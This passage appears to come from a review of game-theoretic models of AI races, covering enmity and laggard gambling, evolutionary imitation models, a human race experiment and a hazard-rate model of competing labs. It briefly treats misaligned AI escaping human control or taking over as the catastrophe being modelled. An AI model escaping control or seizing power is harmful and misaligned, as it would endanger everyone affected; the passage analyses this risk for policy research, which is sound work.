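|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Doubling enmity multiplies the risk by seven in the fourth row and has no effect in the first two. Stafford and colleagues find that enmity never reduces the risk, although most of the other quantities in the model can either raise or lower it. Enmity makes losing worse without making any deployment safer, so it can only add to the temptation to deploy early.

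The jumps are sharp partly because the model has only three levels of knowledge and two states that know all the numbers. In a real race, nobody would know in advance where the boundaries lie, so a forecaster's estimate of the risk would rise with enmity along a smoother curve. But that curve could still be nearly flat in some places and steep in others, and experience on the flat part would give little warning of the steep part.

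### When the laggard gambles

A similar calculation explains the laggard's choice. Suppose it expects to lose for certain if it waits. Deploying its level 1 version gains it e with probability p − δ0, and makes things worse by 1 − e with probability δ0. It should gamble when

e × p > δ0.

In the main example, this approximation puts the boundary at a danger of 15 percent when enmity is 0.3 and 30 percent when it is 0.6. The exact figures are slightly higher, 17.1 and 30.5 percent, mainly because the side behind is still exposed to disasters caused by the leader even if it waits.

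So a laggard cuts corners if it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough. Hostility alone is not enough, because a laggard with very weak technology gains too little from trying. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the same two conditions and adds that, when both hold, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

The fall can be large. In another of the paper's examples, research is slow (α = 0.01), full deployment has an 11 percent danger and partial deployment 1 percent, and σ2 is 0.75. If the level 1 version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race each time a state tries it, solving the model gives these risks:

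| Starting position | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One state behind | 6.7% | 41% |
| Both at level 2 | 6.8% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the state that is behind waits, and being behind hardly matters. Once enmity passes about 0.79, it starts to gamble by deploying a version with an 11 percent danger. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version with a 1 percent danger, so it no longer needs to take the larger risk. In this example, all the extra danger from hostility comes from one state being behind.

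The risk would be lower if the laggard were less capable. If the level 1 version had an 11.5 percent rather than a 14 percent chance of ending the race, the laggard would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the risk with one state behind would be 8 percent.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when the disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, and when there are more than two competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way, since participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

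### When safer technology raises the risk

In the model, improving safety can also backfire. At an enmity of 0.3, reducing the danger of full deployment from 25 to 15 percent raises the risk of disaster from 3.7 to 16 percent, because the states stop holding back. Even if full deployment became almost as safe as partial deployment, the risk would still be above 5 percent.

This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and others, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition can cancel more of it, because a developer can use a safety breakthrough to deploy a more capable system at the same risk as before.

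A complete reversal, where safer technology makes disaster more likely, is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation calls it an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice, because its model produces a reversal only under restrictive assumptions about how safety improvements work and what decides who wins the race. The model with three knowledge levels produces reversals more easily because a state must either stay with the weaker version or jump to the stronger one, so it can't respond to a small improvement by taking slightly more risk.

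The effect also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.6, the same reduction in danger from 25 to 15 percent lowers the risk of disaster from 26.7 to 16 percent, because both states were already deploying fully and could not become less cautious in response. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. A war might make safety research more valuable, provided the states would carry it out and use it.

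For moderate rivals, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would substantially reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer. They worry, for example, that modest progress could persuade armies to field fully autonomous weapons that are now considered too error-prone. But if developers were going to deploy anyway, withholding a safety method would leave their systems less safe, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were.

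### Widening or narrowing the lead

The dangerous case is a war that makes a capable rival more hostile while keeping it just behind. Wartime measures could easily do this, since a blockade or sabotage might stop a rival's research without destroying the systems it already has.

Suppose research moves faster in the version of the last example with an enmity of 0.9 and a 14 percent chance of ending the race, so that each state has a 25 percent chance of advancing per period. The laggard now waits, because it has a reasonable hope of catching up, and the risk of disaster is about 3 percent. If sabotage then stops the laggard's research while the leader's continues, waiting means certain defeat, so the laggard gambles with what it has and the risk rises to 25 percent.

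The leader could keep the laggard from cutting corners by pulling so far ahead that the laggard's technology had almost no chance of winning, or by letting the laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues note that outside powers could likewise make a race safer by helping either side. But helping a laggard that had given up might only lead it to gamble, and holding a rival back is equally risky if it only partly succeeds. Both policies require knowing how capable the rival is and how badly it wants to win, which is hard in peacetime and harder in war. Stafford and colleagues caution against drawing general advice from the result, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap between the two sides.

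The danger from a laggard also depends on whether its own systems can cause a disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on how far the most advanced developer is ahead of safety research, so a laggard adds no danger by racing until it overtakes the leader. In one of the model's equilibria, the leader slows down or pauses, the laggard races until it catches up, and both then keep pace with safety research. Letting a rival catch up looks better in this model than it would if the rival were deploying dangerous systems along the way.

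A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares its older AI discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough that would bring a lasting strategic advantage. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty that forbids most of them nuclear weapons. The shared discoveries keep the laggard from falling further behind, so it can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Cash payments can fail because the gap grows while the laggard stays out of the race, until the leader has no reason to keep paying.

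The deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both states accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the state behind would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share anything.

When Stafford and Trager make losing a quarter as harmful in this example, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. So a greater fear of defeat can sometimes make cooperation easier. This limits the finding that enmity never lowers the risk but doesn't contradict it, because that finding assumes that states ignore each other's past behaviour, which rules out deals enforced by a threat to resume racing. Such deals seem far more plausible during a long rivalry than during a war, when few governments would hand technology to the enemy.

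### If leaders stop fearing disaster more than defeat

The analysis so far assumes that both states prefer defeat to disaster, which is why they hold back when the technology is very dangerous. In the main example, if full deployment has a 45 percent chance of disaster, the risk for the whole race is only 3.7 percent at an enmity of 0.3 and 8.1 percent at 0.6, because neither state deploys fully. As enmity approaches 1, both deploy fully despite the danger, and the risk reaches 48 percent.

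This model also excludes enmity above 1, which would give a state facing certain defeat a reason to deploy even a version that could only fail or cause a disaster. Warning its leaders that the technology could destroy both sides would not deter them and might encourage them.

Leaders may not need to go that far to risk a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis shows that a government will accept some chance of catastrophe to avoid a strategic loss, but it doesn't show that the government considers the loss worse than the catastrophe. In the model, the side behind takes the same kind of gamble even when enmity is well below 1.

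Disbelief in the danger could have the same effect as desperation. The same paper warns that policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction and so underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Suppose both governments think full deployment has a 10 percent chance of disaster when the true figure is 45 percent. They would deploy fully even at an enmity of 0.3, and the risk would be 48 percent instead of 3.7 percent. A war could encourage this mistake if officials came to treat safety warnings as excuses for delay.

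## Evolutionary models of unsafe development, and an experiment that tested one

The race models discussed so far assume that competitors know the rules and the odds and work out their best choice in advance. Evolutionary game theory replaces that calculation with imitation. It describes a population of players who each follow a simple strategy, meet at random and collect payoffs. From time to time a player compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy, so strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread even if no player understands why they work.

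Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used this method to study an AI race. In their model, a player who earns f copies one who earns g with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(g − f))),

where β measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. If β is 0, copying is a coin toss. If β is 0.1, as in their main examples, a player copies somebody who earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. Players also switch rules at random now and then, so no rule dies out for good. The model's output is the share of time that the population spends following each rule in the long run.

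### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Two developers race to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe one skips the precautions and moves s times as fast, so it needs W/s rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together split it. Each round, they also share revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays c for its precautions. An unsafe developer has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings, including the prize, and one that skips precautions half the time has half that probability.

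If the prize per step, B/W, is much larger than b, the revenue and the cost of precautions hardly matter. The average earnings per round are then:

| One developer's rule | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r)sB/W | (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) |

A safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one because it always finishes second. The factor s appears in the bottom row because unsafe developers reach the prize in fewer rounds and so earn more per round.

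A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). Dividing both sides by B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition. In a large population, the rule more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe. The safe rule's two payoffs add up to B/(2W). The unsafe rule's add up to three times (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when

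p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. Developers in this zone would all earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

| Speed advantage, s | Safety is collectively better above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Raising s from 1.5 to 3 moves the dilemma zone upwards and halves its width, from 44 to 22 percentage points. But the narrower zone doesn't mean safer development. If the risk of disaster is 0.8, developers learn to be safe when s is 1.5 and unsafe when it is 3. The zone narrows only because, in the model, unsafe development is now collectively better at any risk below 0.67.

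That verdict defines the collective narrowly, counting only the developers' earnings. Han and colleagues call the region below 1 − 1/s the innovation zone and warn against regulating there. Their warning is reasonable if a company is risking its own money. But if s were 3, the zone would include an AI system with a 60 percent chance of escaping human control, and it would be strange to advise against regulating that. For misalignment, the threshold that matters is 1 − 1/(3s), because it determines what developers do.

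### Why the size of the prize drops out

The prize, B, cancels out of both conditions because making it ten times as large multiplies both the gain from winning and the winner's loss in a disaster by ten. In this limit, a war that only made victory more valuable would leave behaviour unchanged. To change behaviour, conflict has to affect s, the speed a developer gains by cutting corners.

War could raise or lower s. Suppose a system takes 12 months to build and 6 months to test, so a developer that skips the tests is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5). If wartime money halves the building time but the tests still take 6 months, s rises to 2 and the risk needed for safety to spread rises from 0.78 to 0.83. If a chip blockade instead doubles the building time, s falls to 1.25 and the risk needed falls to 0.73.

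These changes are small because an unsafe developer is certain to beat a safe one even with a slight speed advantage. The threshold is therefore already 0.67 when s is barely above 1, and a larger s adds only the benefit of collecting the prize sooner.

The size of the prize matters until it dominates the other payoffs. Han and colleagues include a third rule, under which a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. This rule does not change the thresholds when the prize dominates, but it protects safety when ordinary revenue matters more. With their usual values (b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5), a long race and no outside monitoring, the formulas imply that this rule beats the unsafe rule once p_r passes 0.25 if the prize is negligible. The threshold rises to 0.70 when the prize per step is 10, then levels off at 0.78 as the prize grows. A conflict could therefore do a lot of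 harm to safety by turning a routine commercial technology into a strategic prize, but would do little by raising the stakes of an already enormous one.

The model also leaves out a channel that mattered in the earlier ones. A loser gets none of the prize, which is exactly what a disaster leaves, so enmity is fixed at its maximum of 1. To let it vary, suppose that a developer values its rival's winnings at 1 − e times its own. Repeating the derivation with this change leaves the collective threshold at 1 − 1/s, but safety now spreads when

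p_r > 1 − (2 − e)/((2 + e)s).

With s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33 at zero enmity, 0.60 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.78 at an enmity of 1. Without enmity, the two thresholds coincide and the dilemma disappears. At a risk of 0.7, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 would shift the population from safe to unsafe development. So although B cancels, higher stakes are harmless only if they raise the value of winning and the cost of a disaster together. A war that mainly made defeat worse would still encourage developers to cut corners.

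Safety is harder to sustain with more developers, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. With N developers, the factor 3 in the second threshold becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For s = 1.5, safety spreads only when the risk exceeds 0.94 with five developers, compared with 0.78 with two. Wartime mergers of rival laboratories would help by reducing the number of developers, as they did in some of the one-shot races.

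### Networks, sanctions and pledges

These results assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed developers on networks where each one races only its neighbours. Using a regular grid changed almost nothing. Networks in which a few hubs have many links and most developers have few made the dilemma zone smaller but did not remove it. The hubs leaned towards safety when the prize was close, and making a few of them permanently safe influenced many of the others. The benefit vanished when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, so it depends on hubs earning more by running many races at once. A contest between two or three great powers looks more like the original model, because each power watches all the others.

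Sanctions can close the dilemma zone. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. If the punishment is strong enough to bring both developers to a halt, the punishing rule beats the unsafe one whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Efficient punishment also suppresses fast development of low-risk technology, while rewarding safe rivals does not. Between states, though, slowing a rival down may mean sabotage, and the same paper notes that developers could use cyberattacks simply to get ahead. The model doesn't include retaliation, so it can't show whether such a policy would also raise enmity.

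In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled developers who could sign a mutual safety pledge and were punished only if they signed and then cheated. Unsafe development became rarer in the dilemma zone, and developers of low-risk technology could decline to sign and move quickly. The arrangement works partly through a threat, because developers willing to sign cut corners when a rival refuses. If hostility led one side to refuse, the other side's conditional promise would not protect anyone.

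A deeper problem with applying any of these models to states is that imitation requires many players, repeated races and survivors who can learn from failures. The simulations typically use 100 players, and a player whose project ends in disaster earns nothing but stays in the population. A race for decisive AI might have two serious entrants and happen only once, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. The models are much better suited to companies launching a series of risky products. They are still useful for international races where governments pick up habits from smaller contests, such as when rival states field a series of military systems, each with less testing than the last.

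### What people did in a simplified race

In 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on the original model, published an experiment based on it, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them anonymously and told them each represented a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development advanced a player by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it would last nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points,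 worth £2, and tied players split them.

The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no risk.

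Players who never changed their choice could expect to earn the following number of points:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, the players do far better if both are safe, but a player who mixes safe and unsafe moves can exploit one who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe move followed by eight safe ones carries only a 10 percent risk and wins the whole prize, so the player's expected earnings are about 99 points. Some unsafe play was therefore sensible even in the most dangerous version of the game.

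Fernández Domingos and Han analysed an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when earnings strongly influence whom players imitate, the model predicts unsafe development 99 percent of the time at the lowest of three maximum risk levels, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest.

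From the second round onwards, people instead played unsafe an average of 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time in the three versions. In the riskiest version, a winner who played unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose hypotheses to suit the results. They expected people to choose more safely under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent one, but found no difference. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

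The researchers added the version with a 10 percent maximum risk later, after people's behaviour had departed from the model's predictions. Unsafe play was about eight percentage points higher in that version than in the other two, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the researchers ran the versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, they found no significant effect of the maximum risk.

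The evolutionary model reproduces the general pattern only with a lot of randomness. In the best-fitting version, β is 0.01, so a player copies someone who earns 40 points more only 60 percent of the time. A model this random predicts moderate levels of unsafe play at almost any level of risk, so the fit only weakly supports the theory behind it.

### How far the exploratory findings hold

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. In the most detailed regressions, if a player had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe development in the next round by 1.8 or 1.9. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about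 65 percent of the time.

This could be retaliation, fear of falling behind or copying. Some of the pattern could also arise without either player reacting to the other. If some pairs play recklessly throughout for their own reasons, one player's unsafe move will still predict the other's. The registered analysis accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. The multiplier then falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). That figure may be too low, because players who provoke each other also raise their pair's baseline, so the adjustment removes some of the real effect. The true multiplier probably lies between the two estimates.

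Pham and colleagues refitted the regression to the public data and got almost identical coefficients. They also trained a different kind of statistical model on the data, and the rival's previous move was by far its most useful predictor. Both checks make an error in the analysis less likely, but they use the same participants, so they don't show whether another group would behave the same way.

Even the larger estimate implies only modest escalation. Suppose each player chooses unsafe development 50 percent of the time after a safe move by the rival and 65 percent after an unsafe one. Both players then end up choosing it about 59 percent of the time. If a crisis added 10 percentage points to both players' tendencies, their reactions to each other would bring the total rise to about 12 points. In this model, if a war led one state to cut corners, its rival would cut more corners too, but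 the escalation would level off.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the detailed regressions, each step of lead lowered the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048. Leaving out the player's first move made the effect smaller and no longer significant. The effect also applied only after both players had chosen safe development. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, and the overall association in the simpler regressions was in the same direction.

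Unsafe moves put players ahead, which tends to hide any caution that a lead produces and is partly why the results are hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues found that winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The results are compatible with the earlier model, in which the player who is behind gambles, but a p-value just under 0.05 in one of several exploratory regressions is weak evidence for it.

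### What the experiment leaves out

In this game, a setback harms only the winner who took the risk. A misaligned AI system could harm both sides and everyone else, so a careful player would have to fear a rival's recklessness as well as its victory. Han and colleagues also examined a version of their model in which a disaster destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds stay the same when the prize is much larger than the other earnings, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. That reasoning would not apply to a catastrophe that killed the loser or destroyed its country.

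Players in the experiment could also lose the race and still do fairly well. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose unsafe development could do best by staying half a step behind, collecting the payments from each round and leaving the rival to face the setback. Few governments would be content to lose a strategic race in this way.

The participants were also not much like states. Their average age was 28, and they spent up to two minutes on each decision in a task worth a few pounds. They could not talk to their rivals, inspect them or sign an agreement. Governments have advisers and years to think, which might make them more careful, but they also have bureaucracies that compete for money and leaders who fear looking weak.

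Most importantly for the link between conflict and AI risk, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but kept the rivalry constant, since every pair were strangers competing for the same prize under the same rules. The results are evidence about how people respond to a rival's corner-cutting once they are in a race, but the experiment did not compare friends with enemies, or peace with war.

### An experiment that would vary conflict

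A follow-up could vary enmity through the payments. Researchers would pay each player a share, 1 − e, of any prize that the rival won and kept. In a friendly pair, with e at 0.2, the loser would receive 80 percent of the winner's prize. In a hostile pair, with e at 1, the loser would receive nothing, as in the original game. Randomly assigning pairs to the two conditions during the same weeks would avoid the differences in nationality and timing.

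A maximum risk of 50 percent would make this a sharp test, because the evolutionary model would then predict a switch from safe to unsafe play at an enmity of about 0.6, if players could only be always safe or always unsafe. If friendly and hostile pairs played the same way, that would be evidence against both the model and the idea that enmity makes competitors cut safety.

An experiment could simulate an unexpected war by telling some randomly chosen friendly pairs, after a few rounds, that losers would no longer receive a share of the prize. Comparing them with friendly pairs in the same round whose rules had not changed would show whether a sudden rise in enmity alters behaviour, and how quickly. Another group could return to the friendly rules some rounds after the same change, to test whether habits formed in war persist after it ends.

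Hostility may work through feelings as well as stakes. To separate the two, the researchers could give some pairs a hostile story about their rival while keeping the payments the same. They could also let a setback wipe out both players' earnings in half the pairs, which would bring the game closer to a shared catastrophe. To isolate how people respond to an unsafe move, they could have a computer play the rival and choose some of its moves at random, although people may be less vengeful toward a computer than toward a person.

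The study would have to be larger than the original. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points, it would need about 135 people per condition if partners behaved independently, and up to twice as many if they behaved alike. Varying enmity, the kind of setback and the story together would take well over a thousand people. A smaller version with officials or military officers would give better evidence about governments, but could detect only large effects.

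Language models would cost much less than human participants. Pham and colleagues have already run AI agents through the same race, using prompts that described a company's executive as believing either in mutual restraint or in winning at the rival's expense. But their results give a reason not to use the agents as stand-ins for people. Human participants' taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played, whereas telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. An agent told that its rival is an enemy might play unsafely only because it is following the prompt.

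## A calibrated model of racing laboratories that is written in hazard rates

Most of the models above give one probability of disaster for a whole race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, instead gives a hazard for each month, so readers can see when the danger comes and how much a month of delay is worth. The competitors are AI companies racing through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when an AI system can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

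### How the hazard builds up

Each lab's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Better systems also do better research, so with the same compute, progress is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and F reaches 0.5 after about 15 months.

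Safety knowledge, S, builds up alongside capability. At full speed a lab adds 0.086 units a month, or about 1.03 a year. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The two terms in brackets correspond to Bostrom's state risk and step risk. The state hazard is h(F), and the step hazard is the danger per unit of new capability, k(F), times the speed of progress. During a pause, the step hazard falls to zero but the state hazard continues. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and a year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

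Slowing down therefore has opposing effects. The lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there. At full speed, a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.083, the value of a month, V, and quotes it as 8.3 percent a month. Compressing the same advances into less time does lasting harm in this model because safety knowledge grows with calendar time. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative and slowing down would be more dangerous.

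Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and places three quarters of that hazard in the second half of the climb. The hazard therefore averages about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 percent a month for the last three.

The 75 percent is an input to the scenario that the model does not test. Like the 18 months and the number of companies, it comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group offers the figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also guesses that strict outside risk assessment would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same cut and derives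 the value of a month of safety research from it, so that value depends on a guess about a different policy.

### When a racing lab stops slowing down

There are N labs, and each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everybody's stake. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. A lab that finishes after T months wins with probability

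p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs).

This has the same form as the contest function in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with time in place of performance. The decisiveness, κ, is 0.075 a month in the baseline, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

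A lab's payoff is e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B), where H is the industry's cumulative hazard and r is the rate at which the lab discounts the future. Suppose all N labs are level and one considers taking a month longer:

- The industry's cumulative hazard falls by V/N, because the lab runs only one of the N programmes.
- The lab loses a fraction r of its payoff by waiting a month longer for it.
- Its chance of winning falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, (Π + NB)/N, gives a loss of κπ(N − 1)/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

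The lab stops slowing down when the benefit equals the two losses. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule every lab slows by the same amount. The whole of V then counts as a benefit and nobody's odds of winning change, so the labs stop slowing down when

V = r.

With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold in the racing condition is 0.75 percent + 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that removes less than 0.083 of cumulative hazard, even though the labs together would accept a month that removed a thirtieth as much.

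Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research and then chose κ to produce that share, so the 8.3 percent is not independent evidence that labs race hard. The model does show how the outcome would change if one of its terms changed.

### How risk responds

| Case | Compute spent on research | Length (months) | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
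| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% | 1.39 |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 1.68 |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% | 0.67 |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 1.68 |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 0.63 |

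Raising decisiveness from half its baseline value to the full value doubles the cumulative hazard. Doubling decisiveness again raises the hazard by only about a fifth, because labs always reserve 5 percent of compute for safety and so hit a cap of 95 percent on research. A war economy might get round the cap by building more data centres, which the model doesn't include.

The common rule's 6 percent chance of catastrophe is close to a limiting case, because it requires a research share of 0.06 percent for nearly six years, which is almost a standstill. The labs accept this partly because the model has no foreign competitor and their payoffs leave out customers, who would be waiting for better AI. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

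Gan also reruns the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no positive value of κ fits, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepted those figures for this scenario would have little reason to think that fiercer competition made labs much faster.

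### How much of the danger the contest explains

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. The percentage of the danger attributed to each reason depends on which one Gan removes first.

Making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead first counts all the hazard it creates but still competes for the prize, it stops slowing down at V = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 percent a month, and the risk is 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the share is 69 percent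 when the contest is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second and 44 percent on average.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large. Anyone who claims that hostility drives nearly all the risk would therefore need to state what they assumed about the other force.

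Spending more on safety lowers the risk, but competition offsets some of the gain. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would put all the rest into research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4 percent. When safety research becomes more productive, labs speed up, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. This is risk compensation again, but without the complete reversals that Stafford and colleagues found.

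Safety work also doesn't have to take compute from research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single regulated lab that diverts compute from customers to safety and spends more of it early, when it protects against more of the hazard to come. This lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability, but customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. The trade-off between safety and performance is therefore weaker for a lab that can divert compute from many customers. But according to one lab's 2026 accounts, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, compared with 45 percent in the model.

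### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, as the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve.

Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, which almost stops adding hazard. If its rivals had not responded, the risk would have been about 61 percent. The two rivals still run their programmes, and each still gains by beating the other. A pledge by all three labs to slow down would also fail without enforcement. At the agreed speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that would persuade a lab to keep waiting, so each would speed up again.

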